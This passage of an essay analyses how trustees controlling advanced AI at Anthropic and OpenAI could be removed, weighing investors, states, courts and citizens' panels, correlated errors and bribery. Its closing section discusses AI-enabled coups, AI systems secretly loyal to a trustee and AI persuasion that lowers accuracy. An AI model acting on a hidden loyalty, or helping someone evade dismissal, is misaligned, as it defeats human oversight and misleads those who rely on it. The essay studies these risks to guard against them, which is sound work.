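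Still, the episode showed that two groups had an effective veto that no charter mentioned. The staff could quit, and Microsoft could hire them and give them computers to work on. Like the budget cuts Justice White described in *Bowsher*, such pressure works whether or not a removal rule gives those groups a formal say.

Anthropic's trust would face the same problem if its directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. The directors have enough votes to do so if all four seats are filled and they vote together. But the founders lead the company's main teams and would keep their 50.1% of the general votes. The trustees' best protection would be a reason for the dismissal that employees could check for themselves.

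### Should investors be able to override the trustees?

If trustees choose their own successors and nobody else can dismiss them, bad appointments can last a long time. Fried and Reiter argued in 2026 that guardians who cannot be removed are dangerous, and that a power for investors to override them is a useful restraint. On this view, Anthropic's failsafe is a strength of its design. Trustees own no shares, so they don't lose money when they make mistakes, while investors do if the trustees are incompetent or serve some private cause.

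Ben & Jerry's illustrates the worry. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Unilever could choose only a minority of the members, and the others chose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever bore most of the costs of the board's decision but could not simply replace the board.

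Unilever found another way in 2022, when it sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling there. The board sued, failed to get an emergency order blocking the sale, and later settled. In December 2025 Magnum, the ice-cream business that Unilever had just split off, introduced new rules for the board, including a nine-year limit on service, and declared the chair and two other members ineligible to continue. Hungary's parliament used a new retirement age for judges in much the same way. An owner that cannot dismiss a guardian may still be able to change who qualifies as one.

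Fried and Reiter's side can cite this history to show how long a conflict can last when there is no agreed way to replace a guardian. Their opponents can point out that the owner overcame guardians who were doing what the merger agreement had set them up to do. The case doesn't show which kind of failure is worse for advanced AI, where a trustee's mistake could do far more harm than lost sales.

The objection to an investor override is that it gives power over the trust to the people the trust exists to restrain. Anthropic created its trust in case the pursuit of profit conflicted with the safe development of AI, and investors will most want to override the trustees when that happens.

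In the earlier example of good and bad trustees, suppose nine trustees in ten are good, and a trustee has just blocked the release of a very profitable model. If investors would back removal with probability 0.8 whether or not the trustee had good grounds, their consent is no evidence of whether the trustee is good, and the odds that the trustee is good stay at 9 to 1.

The investors' consent could even mislead anyone who treats it as evidence of misconduct. Suppose bad trustees usually let profitable but dangerous models through, so that investors back the removal of a bad trustee with probability only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a good one. Their consent then multiplies the odds that the trustee is good by 4, to 36 to 1.

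Investors would be better judges of other faults. If a trustee took bribes, became too ill to serve or started to follow a foreign government's instructions, investors would probably suffer along with everyone else, and they would have the money to investigate. A charter could limit their key to such causes and have a body outside the company decide whether one applies. This would keep much of the restraint that Fried and Reiter want, without letting investors dismiss a trustee for being expensive.

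Their argument has also fit Anthropic less well since the listing. It relies on investors who can judge the trustees from outside the company's management. If Mowshowitz is right, the override now depends on the founders and employees, who are the managers and their staff. The founders, like investors, have a large financial stake, although each has promised to give away 80% of it. But that stake doesn't make them independent of management, and ordinary investors can no longer overrule them.

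### Does anyone hold a key for the public?

An independent key-holder should be able to refuse the company without losing money, a job or influence. Few of the people who could remove or weaken an AI trustee at either company meet that standard.

| Key-holder | Power | Independence from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Choose their own successors | No shares, but founders helped to choose the first trustees |
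| Anthropic's founders | Probably one consent to weakening the trust | None, as they run the company |
| Anthropic's employees | Probably another consent to weakening the trust | Low, as management employs them |
| Large, long-standing Anthropic stockholders | Can go to court to enforce the trust | Often separate from management, but with money at stake |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Remove the company's directors and probably one another | Low for those who also sit on the company's board |

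Anthropic's trustees are the most independent people in the table, but a removal rule would apply to them, so other independent people would have to judge whether to remove them. If the trustees and the company agreed on a course that harmed everyone else, the trustees, founders and employees would all be unlikely to object, even though the founders and employees may well care about the mission as much as the trustees do, and they know far more about the company than outsiders could.

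The public has no vote on removing trustees. State attorneys general can go to court to hold a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation to its purposes, but no body that represents people outside the United States has that power. Both organisations name humanity as the beneficiary, yet most people cannot bring a complaint that a key-holder would have to answer.

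## Could states, courts and citizens' panels each hold a key?

Nearly everyone with a say over today's AI trustees works for the company, owns part of it or sits on the same board. States, courts and panels of ordinary citizens could be more independent, but each has its own weaknesses.

| | States | A court | A citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well | Whether anyone will enforce the removal | What happened, and whether it broke a stated rule | Whether the conduct betrayed the public's trust |
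| Who might capture it | Stronger governments, or a trustee offering access to AI | Whoever appoints, pays or threatens the judges | Whoever recruits or briefs the members |
| How it stalls | Bargaining and absence | Long cases, empty seats | Nobody convenes it, or members drop out |
| Whom it represents | Citizens, as far as their governments do | Nobody, as it applies a rule | A sample of the public that nobody elected |

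### States can enforce a removal, but they bargain

A government can order the data centres on its territory to ignore a dismissed trustee, and it can arrest anyone who resists. Courts and panels need a government's help to do either. This is a good reason to give states a key, though it applies mainly to the few that host the data centres.

Governments also have interests unrelated to the trustee's conduct. The International Criminal Court's member states voted on 24 July 2026 to remove its prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct, which he denies. Some of his supporters argued that the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders were at stake. The United States had announced a campaign against the court a week earlier, and Venezuela said hours after the vote that it would leave the court, according to ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026).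 The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands denied that the vote was a proxy for any case. Outsiders cannot tell how many governments decided on the evidence alone.

The United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* puts the majority at 82 states, above the 63 needed to remove a prosecutor but two short of the 84 needed to remove a judge. According to the United Nations transcript of the session's opening, 11 of the 125 members faced losing their votes over unpaid dues. The threshold counts all members, including those who cannot vote, so each lost vote would have helped Khan.

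How a charter counts states matters as much as which states take part. Suppose six states with a total of 100 million people form three regional blocs. The North has A (40 million) and B (5 million), the South has C (25 million) and D (5 million), and the East has E (15 million) and F (10 million). A bloc consents only if both its members agree.

| Rule for the states' key | Fewest states that can block | Smallest share of people that can block | Smallest share that can approve |
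|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, 4 of 6 needed | 3 | 20% (B, D and F) | 35% |
| Regional blocs, 2 of 3 needed | 2, from different regions | 10% (B and D) | 55% |
| Votes by population, two thirds needed | 1 (A) | 35% | 70% |

One vote per state favours small countries, and weighting by population gives the largest a veto. If states are grouped into regional blocs, the result depends on who draws the regions. States A and B cannot block together because they are in the same bloc, but B and D can, even though they have less than a quarter as many people as A and B.

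Real countries differ more in population than those in the example. Under a two-thirds rule among the 193 members of the United Nations, the 65 smallest, with about 1% of the world's people, could block a removal. If votes were weighted by population, India and China could block it together with about 35%. A simple majority rule would reduce both problems. In the example, A would then need an ally to block a population-weighted vote.

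### Courts need a charge they can test

A court can hear witnesses, compare their accounts with documents and give reasons for its conclusion, as South Korea's Constitutional Court did. It can judge an AI trustee this way only if the charter states the grounds for removal, since no evidence can prove or disprove a charge such as "loss of confidence". The court also needs jurisdiction over the trustee, which a treaty or contract would have to provide, and enough judges in office to reach a verdict.

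The court's standard of proof also affects how hard it is to remove a trustee. Suppose the evidence leaves a court 80% sure that a trustee took bribes. If the court asks only whether bribery is more likely than not, it approves removal. If it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, it refuses, and someone who is probably corrupt keeps control of the AI system. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals because a conviction can take away someone's liberty. Losing a trustee's post is much less severe, so a lower standard makes sense, provided that the court applies it to specific charges.

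Judges can also be pressured from outside. The Associated Press article *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work* reports that US sanctions led to closed bank accounts and revoked visas for judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court. A government that wanted to protect an AI trustee could threaten judges in the same way.

### Athens put its officials before hundreds of jurors

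Citizens' panels are the least familiar of the three, but ancient Athens used them to judge officials. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, the Assembly of citizens voted ten times a year on whether officials were doing their jobs properly. A general who lost this vote went on trial before a popular court and returned to office if the jurors acquitted him. Removal therefore required both bodies, but the Assembly did not have to wait for an accuser because it voted regularly.

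Any male Athenian citizen over thirty could serve as a juror, unless he owed the state money or had lost his civil rights. Athenians took elaborate precautions against bribery. On the day of the trial, one lottery chose the jurors, another assigned each of them to a courtroom, and a third assigned the presiding officials. Most courts had about 500 jurors, and the most important cases went before 1,500. Jurors voted secretly with small bronze ballots, and a tie acquitted the defendant.

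The year's list had about 6,000 men, so someone who wanted 50 friendly votes in a court of 500 would have had to bribe about 600 men on the list in advance. After the draw there was little time to bribe anyone, because even a major trial lasted only a day. But this also meant that jurors had only a day to understand the evidence.

Athenian jurors were also accountable to nobody. Matthew Landauer's *Dangerous Counsel* quotes the historian Jennifer Tolbert Roberts, who observed that an Athenian could face impeachment "for giving bad advice, but not for taking it". This freedom protected jurors from reprisals, but it also meant they risked nothing by deciding carelessly.

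The most notorious Athenian removal bypassed these courts. In 406 BC the Assembly itself judged the generals who had won the sea battle of Arginusae but failed to rescue shipwrecked sailors. In Xenophon's account, published by Perseids, a citizen named Euryptolemus proposed separate trials, with time for both the accusers and the defence. The Assembly accepted his proposal, then rejected it in a second vote. It condemned eight generals together, and the six who were in Athens were executed. According to the continuation of the account at Perseus, the Athenians soon regretted this and voted to bring complaints against those who had misled them. The case is a good argument for requiring a second body's agreement, since a court might have calmed the crowd or at least heard each general separately.

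### California lets one group of citizens accuse and another convict

Every California county draws a grand jury of residents at least once a year, according to the Contra Costa County Superior Court. These juries investigate local government and can accuse a local officer of "willful or corrupt misconduct". Normally 12 jurors must agree to an accusation, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. Most grand juries have 19 members. The required number is 8 in a county with 11 grand jurors and 14 in a county with 23.

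An accusation leads to a trial before a different jury, which must be unanimous and sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict. If it convicts, the court orders the officer's removal, under the procedure in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010). The grand jury is less representative than one chosen purely by lottery, because judges usually screen volunteers before the draw.

In December 2021 a grand jury accused Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County, of favouring campaign donors and other well-connected people when issuing permits to carry concealed guns, among other charges. Her trial began the following September, and she retired while the jury was deliberating. She asked the trial court to drop the case, but it refused, and the jury convicted her on all six remaining counts. The California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *The People v. Laurie Smith* (2024) because the conviction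 still barred her from serving on juries. An AI trustee's charter should likewise let a case continue after a resignation. Otherwise a trustee could leave just before the verdict and later return with a clean record.

Smith stayed in office for more than ten months after the accusation. San Mateo County found a quicker way to remove its sheriff, Christina Corpus. Its governing board referred her case to the grand jury in November 2024, and the grand jury returned an accusation seven months later, according to the San Mateo County District Attorney's *Civil Grand Jury Returned Accusation* (2025). In the meantime, voters had given the board the power to dismiss a sheriff for cause if four of its five members agreed.

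San Mateo County's *Board of Supervisors Meeting to be Scheduled to Consider Next Steps* (2025) reports that a retired judge heard sworn evidence for ten days and found several causes for removal. Eight days later the board dismissed Corpus unanimously (San Mateo Daily Journal), while the grand jury's case was still waiting for trial (Courthouse News). The board's route was quicker, but the politicians who made the final decision had already referred her for accusation.

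### Ireland put a citizens' assembly before parliament and the voters

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to prepare constitutional changes. In 2016 it convened 99 citizens, chaired by a senior judge, to consider subjects including its constitutional ban on abortion. In April 2017, 87% voted that the ban should not stay as it was, and 64% supported allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then recommended repeal, and parliament called a referendum. In May 2018, voters approved the change by 66.4%, so the members' views were evidently not far from the public's.

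Another citizens' assembly later recommended changes on the family and care, and in March 2024 the government put two proposals to voters in its own wording. Voters rejected both, with 67.7% against one and 73.9% against the other. In such a process, parliament can change the question after the assembly has answered it and before the final vote. A panel considering an AI trustee's removal should therefore vote on the exact charge and order that the other bodies will receive.

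In 2018 the assembly had to replace seven members because a recruiter had approached people through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors. The recruiter seems to have done this for convenience, but anyone who wanted to pack a panel could use the same method.

### A lottery for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to draw a panel from all of humanity to deliberate on the climate and ecological crisis. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, organisers used a NASA population database to choose 100 points on the globe by lottery, then found local organisations to recruit people near each one. Sixty members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, half were women, and 70 earned ten dollars a day or less, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) report in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*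 that members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks hearing experts and deliberating.

No existing body of states has as many poor people among its decision-makers. But 100 people are a rough sample of eight billion. If 55% of the world would favour removing a trustee after hearing the evidence, a perfectly random panel of 100 would still fail to produce a majority for removal about 18% of the time. A panel of 1,000, the size the organisers hope to reach, would fail about 0.1% of the time.

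Members need time to learn, but over eleven weeks a government or trustee could find and pressure them. About a third of a panel drawn in proportion to world population would come from India and China. Members who live under authoritarian governments might not feel free to vote against their rulers' wishes, so a secret ballot matters even more than it did in Athens.

Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far been smaller and only advisory. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, which appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes another assembly, which wanted new commercial data centres in Scotland to set up trusts for nearby communities. In July 2026 a group of researchers and campaigners called for a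 permanent "citizens' track" in the UN's dialogue on AI governance, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

All this shows that ordinary people can discuss AI policy. Deciding whether a named person has abused a position is a different task, for which Athenian and Californian juries are better precedents.

### How much do organisers steer a panel?

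People change their minds in these settings. The political scientist James Fishkin runs *deliberative polls*, which survey a random sample of people before and after they hear experts and talk in small groups. In a 1994 British poll on crime, the share who thought imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38% over a weekend. In a 2019 American poll, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

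It is less clear that discussion itself causes the change. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, and found that most of the shift came while jurors visited the site and took in information, before formal deliberation began. One jury of about a dozen people is weak evidence. But if the result is typical, whoever chooses the briefing material and witnesses has more influence than whoever leads the discussion.

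A panel's mix of members also affects its judgment. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, groups of liberals from Boulder and groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs discussed subjects such as climate change. Both became more extreme and more uniform in their views. In a separate study of about 500 mock juries, discussion made judgments harsher when jurors already leaned towards harsh punishment, and more lenient when they leaned towards leniency. Deliberation can therefore strengthen a panel's first impression of an accused trustee.

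The accused and the accusers should each choose some of the witnesses and have equal time, which Athenian courts measured with water clocks. An independent office should check the written briefing, and a trustee with a persuasive AI system should have no private contact with members. These rules make it harder for one side to control a briefing, though they cannot make it neutral.

### Should each body answer the same question?

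The obvious way to combine the three is to give each the task that suits it best. The court would find the facts, the citizens' panel would judge whether they amount to a breach of trust, and the states would consent to the removal. The International Criminal Court handled the case against Khan in a similar way. United Nations investigators gathered the facts, three outside judges assessed whether they amounted to misconduct, and the member states decided.

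The investigators found evidence of non-consensual sexual contact. The judges complained that the investigators had not said which witnesses they believed, and concluded, using the criminal standard of proof, that the findings did not establish misconduct. Each group had left it to the other to decide which witnesses were credible. The member states' governing committee nevertheless voted 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to continue the case.

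The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Statement by the International Criminal Court Committee* (2026) argues that the judges should have sent the report back because they had heard no witnesses and so were badly placed to decide. It adds that a criminal standard cannot bind a political body deciding whether someone keeps a job. Other lawyers thought the states should accept the judges' conclusion. One told Middle East Eye that diplomats should not negotiate over legal findings.

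Judges' findings are a weak safeguard if governments can ignore them whenever they like, but in this case the finding reflected a gap in the procedure at least as much as the evidence. If the judges had held a binding key, that gap would have kept Khan in office. In San Mateo, by contrast, the judge who found the facts had heard the witnesses himself.

If the court, the panel and the states each answer a different question in turn, any one of them can stop a removal. The panel has nothing to judge unless the court finds the facts proved, and the states have nothing to approve unless the panel finds a breach. If each body has a 0.8 probability of supporting the removal of a bad trustee, as in the earlier examples, the trustee is removed only about half the time, just as under a 3-of-3 rule.

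It also protects good trustees less well than a 3-of-3 rule does. If the court wrongly finds that a good trustee took bribes, and the panel and the states accept that finding, the trustee looks guilty to them and each backs removal with probability 0.8. The chance of a wrongful removal is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

| Arrangement | Chance of removing a bad trustee | Chance of removing a good trustee |
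|---|---|---|
| Same question, any 2 of 3 | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| Same question, all 3 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Divided questions | 0.512 | 0.064 |
| Divided questions, with a better court (0.95 and 0.01) | 0.608 | 0.006 |

The argument for dividing the questions is that specialists make fewer mistakes. The last row shows that a very good court would greatly reduce wrongful removals. But even a perfect court would raise the chance of removing a bad trustee only to 0.64, because the panel and the states could still stop the case. To match the 2-of-3 rule's 0.896, each of the three bodies would have to be right about a bad trustee more than 96% of the time.

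The result can also depend on which body answers which question. Suppose the court believes that a trustee secretly sold access to the AI system and that this broke the charter. The panel agrees that the sale happened but thinks the charter allowed it. The states doubt that the sale happened but would consider it a breach. If all three vote on whether the trustee should go, only the court says yes, and the trustee stays. If the panel decides what happened and the states decide whether it was a breach, both answers go against the trustee. If they swap questions, both answers favor the trustee, who stays. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this kind of conflict the *doctrinal paradox*. Whoever writes the charter can therefore influence verdicts in advance.

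A better arrangement would separate the investigation from the decision. A tribunal would hear the witnesses, state which of them it believed and publish its findings. The court, the panel and the states would then each decide whether the trustee had committed a breach serious enough to justify removal. They could reject a finding if they explained why. Any two could remove the trustee, so no single body could block a removal. But all three would still rely on one record, so a mistake in it could mislead them all.

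If the court and the panel agreed on a removal but the states refused, the governments hosting the data centres might not enforce it, which would give the states the veto that the 2-of-3 rule was meant to deny them. Those governments should therefore promise by treaty, before any case arises, to enforce every valid removal, including any they voted against. Some might break the promise, but they would have to do so openly.

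## Can several bodies be captured together?

The calculations for three bodies assumed that they err independently. Suppose instead that one time in ten a single cause, such as a convincing forgery, makes all three vote to remove a good trustee, and that otherwise they err independently as before. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chance of a wrongful removal rises from 0.001 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.101. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it rises from 0.028 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.125.

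The last two columns of this table cover the reverse case, where a common cause makes all the bodies refuse to remove a bad trustee one time in ten.

| Rule | Good trustee removed, independent errors | Good trustee removed, with common cause | Bad trustee kept, independent errors | Bad trustee kept, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.194 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.488 | 0.539 |
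| 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.152 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.100 | 0.672 | 0.705 |

Requiring all three bodies to agree, instead of two of the three, prevents about 96% of wrongful removals when errors are independent. With the common cause, it prevents only about a fifth of them and still keeps far more bad trustees in office. While the common cause occurs one time in ten, no threshold or number of extra bodies can bring the risk of wrongful removal below 0.1. Halving that frequency to one time in twenty would lower the 2-of-3 risk to 0.077, which is below the risk under a 5-of-5 rule at the original frequency.

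### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs safer by majority vote. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, a given pair should fail together only once in a million runs.

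Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote another eighteen. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked their answers against those of a heavily tested program.

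Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs, although independence would predict less than one shared failure.

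About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, since the programmers named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Experience didn't reliably prevent them either. The most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others. A court, a citizens' panel and a group of governments could likewise all misread the same technical log without speaking to one another.

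The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence can overstate how much voting helps, not that voting is useless. Supporters of the method objected, and the pair replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described the work inaccurately. The question is topical again because AI makes extra versions easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

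### What correlated votes do to a jury

In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's jury theorem to votes that are not independent. He showed that a majority vote is still more likely to be right than the average voter if the average correlation between votes is below a certain limit.

Suppose that the evidence is clear in four cases out of five, and each member is then right 70% of the time. In the fifth case the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is therefore right 60% of the time overall, as in the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem. Majority votes in groups of three and five are about as accurate as they were in that example. But a majority vote of 101 members is right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the votes were independent. Adding more members would not help, because most members are wrong whenever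 the evidence is misleading.

A stronger correlation can make a group's majority vote less accurate than a single member. Suppose the evidence is misleading in half of all cases, and each member is right 30% of the time in those cases and 95% of the time in the rest. A single member is right 62.5% of the time, a majority of three about 60%, and the majority of a very large group about 50%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem that fits the milder example, where large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension. Bodies judging an AI trustee would each know more if they all worked from one full record, but they would share its errors. Gathering evidence separately would make their errors less alike, but some bodies would know too little to judge.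 A sensible compromise is to share the original documents and testimony while each body hires its own analysts. Ladha also saw free speech as a remedy, because people who hear opposing views are less likely to make the same mistake.

### What it costs to buy several bodies

Bribery can also make several bodies fail together. Suppose an outsider wants to buy the removal of a good trustee, and a friend of the trustee is willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent it. The outsider makes offers first, the friend sees them and responds, and each body sells its decision to whoever offers more. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that in contests of this kind, the cheapest coalition to buy is often larger than the rule requires.

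Under a 2-of-3 rule, two refusals stop the removal. If the outsider pays only two bodies, the friend can get the third to refuse for almost nothing and then has to outbid the outsider for just one more. The outsider must therefore offer each of the two $10 million, or $20 million in total. Paying all three bodies $5 million each costs only $15 million, and the friend would still have to spend more than $10 million to win back two.

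*Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) shows how to calculate the budget that the first buyer needs under any voting rule. When all n bodies have equal votes and k of them must agree, an outsider who moves first needs n ÷ (n − k + 1) times the rival's budget. A trustee who moves first to buy refusals needs n ÷ k times the outsider's budget.

| Rule | Outsider moves first to buy a removal | Trustee moves first to buy refusals |
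|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1.5 times the rival's budget | 1.5 times |
| 3 of 3 | 3 times | 1 times |
| 3 of 5 | 1.67 times | 1.67 times |
| 4 of 5 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 5 of 5 | 5 times | 1 times |

Using the same method, Le Breton and colleagues find that someone buying votes to pass a United Nations Security Council resolution would need about 6.4 times an opponent's budget, because each of the five permanent members can veto it. Someone who moved first to block a resolution would only need to match the opponent's budget.

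These multiples add up when several bodies must all consent. If a removal needs a majority of three judges (1.5) and a majority of five panel members (1.67), an outsider needs 3.17 times the rival's budget. A trustee buying refusals can concentrate on the cheaper body and needs only 1.5 times the outsider's budget. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) adds that splitting a legislature can encourage a chamber to add internal hurdles, since a chamber that is harder to win attracts larger offers. If the three judges adopted a unanimity rule, for example, buying their consent would take 3 times the rival's budget instead of 1.5, but one judge could block any removal. A charter should therefore fix each key-holder's internal voting rule as well as the number of keys.

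Facchini and Testa (2009), in *Reforming Legislatures*, argue that more bodies do not always cost more to buy. In their model, a lobby bargains with legislators before a deadline. The legislators' threat to reject the lobby's proposal is credible only if they have enough time left, and a second chamber uses up some of that time. When time is short, an extra chamber can therefore make them easier to capture. Strict time limits on a removal might have a similar effect, although they also prevent a trustee from stalling.

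### Bribes that cost almost nothing

All these prices assume a rival buyer. Without one, capture can be nearly free. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows this with an example of three neighbours and a property developer, and the same argument applies to key-holders. Suppose each of three bodies would count the removal of a good trustee as a loss of $10 million, and two keys are enough to remove it. An outsider offers each body one dollar for turning its key, plus $10 million if that key is decisive.

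If neither of the other two bodies turns its key, the removal fails whatever the third body does. If both turn theirs, the removal happens anyway. In either case, the third body gains a dollar by turning its key. If exactly one other body turns its key, the third body's key causes the removal, but the outsider's payment covers the loss. Each body therefore gains by turning its key whatever the others do. When all three do so, no single key is decisive, and the outsider pays three dollars in total.

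A 3-of-3 rule defeats this scheme because every key is then decisive, so the outsider would owe $30 million. But a trustee can use the same scheme to buy refusals under a 3-of-3 rule. One refusal blocks a removal, so if all three bodies refuse, no single refusal is decisive.

Dal Bó finds two defences that work in different circumstances. The first is public voting, which puts each body's reputation at risk. If voting against the evidence costs each body $2 million in lost reputation whatever the outcome, the outsider must pay at least $6 million. The second is secret voting, under which the outsider can reward only the overall result and has to promise two of the bodies $10 million each. Secrecy is better when voters care mainly about the result, and publicity is better when they care about their own record. This supports having judges sign published reasons while members of a citizens'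 panel vote secretly.

The scheme depends on the bodies trusting the briber to pay and on nobody reporting the offer. The more people who receive an offer, the less plausible it is that none of them will report it. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, considered a briber who does not know how much each member objects to a proposal. To be sure of winning a simultaneous vote, the briber has to approach at least 50% more members than the votes needed. Winning 50 votes on a panel of 99 would mean bribing at least 75 people, any of whom might go to the police.

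The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa seems to have followed similar logic when he tried to corrupt a jury in the 1960s. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, it made sense to make small, visible offers to more jurors than he needed, because each offer suggested that the other jurors had already agreed. An associate, Edward Partin, testified against him, and Hoffa went to prison.

### Where common causes come from

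James Madison argued in 1788, in *Federalist 62*, that a second chamber protects people from corruption "in proportion to the dissimilarity in the genius of the two bodies". He wanted the two to differ in every way that still let them work together. Meeting and voting separately is not enough to make them different.

Political parties soon weakened the separation that Madison had designed. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that how closely Congress and the presidency check each other depends much more on competition between parties than on rivalry between the two branches. Legislators tend to protect a president from their own party and investigate one from the other party. A rule that requires two chambers to agree therefore works differently depending on who won the last election. For an AI trustee, the equivalent of a party might be a military alliance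 that includes the leading states in two regional blocs and supplies many of the judges.

Opposed parties may not always make better guardians. *Government corruption and legislative procedures* presents a model in which a second chamber makes legislators more accountable when the same party controls both chambers, but not necessarily when different parties do. But that model relies on voters who reward and punish legislators, and most key-holders over an AI trustee would not face such voters.

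A shared appointing authority is easier to detect than a shared loyalty. In Hungary, for example, Fidesz appointees held formally separate offices but all owed them to the party. A government can also influence bodies indirectly. If it chooses both the committee that nominates judges and the agency that recruits citizens' panels, it influences the courts and the panels without appointing any of their members.

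Money can connect bodies that have no other links. The United States is responsible for 22% of the United Nations' regular budget, and a long delay in paying could weaken several UN bodies at once. A trustee may also be a major donor. The OpenAI Foundation announced in October 2025 that it would initially commit $25 billion to health and resilience against AI risks. If a trustee with that much to give funded universities, legal institutes and civic groups, many of the experts key-holders consult would have a reason not to offend it.

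A shared source of information is the hardest connection to see, because bodies that repeat the same source seem to confirm each other independently. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies reported that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission later found that they had relied almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. The signers of the Bybit transfer made a similar mistake when they all trusted the same screen.

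### When the trustee controls advanced AI

A trustee with an advanced AI system can try to persuade every key-holder at the same time. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured AI persuasion in three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%. Personalised messages and larger models made less difference. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would shift opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

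Effects in real election campaigns were smaller but still noticeable. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI that supported one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the version that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

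These participants had little at stake and usually heard only one side, whereas a judge would hear both. The experiments therefore do not show that an AI could talk a court into a false verdict. But even partial success would help the trustee. If its system lowered each body's chance of removing a bad trustee from 0.8 to 0.65, the chance of removal would fall from 0.90 to 0.72 under a 2-of-3 rule, and from 0.51 to 0.27 under a 3-of-3 rule.

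In Forethought's 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people seizing power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check, particularly if they obey one leader. OpenAI's employees were able to defeat its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. A trustee whose AI systems did most of its work would have less to fear from such a threat, or from engineers who refused to help it stay in control after it was dismissed.

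The Forethought researchers also warned about *secret loyalties*, in which someone trains an AI system to serve their interests while it appears to serve its users. If the court, the panel and the governments all used a system secretly loyal to the trustee to search evidence or draft reports, the trustee could influence each of them without contacting any official. The researchers recommended audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to powerful systems, so that no small group has capabilities that nobody else can match.

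AI could also make key-holders harder to deceive. A citizens' panel with a good AI system could compare thousands of records, find contradictions in a trustee's testimony and have technical claims explained in its members' own languages. But AI can also mislead people. In an online quiz experiment with 1,242 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that quiz takers' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when an AI argued for correct answers and fell by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Whether AI helps a key-holder therefore depends greatly on who chose the system and what instructions it follows.

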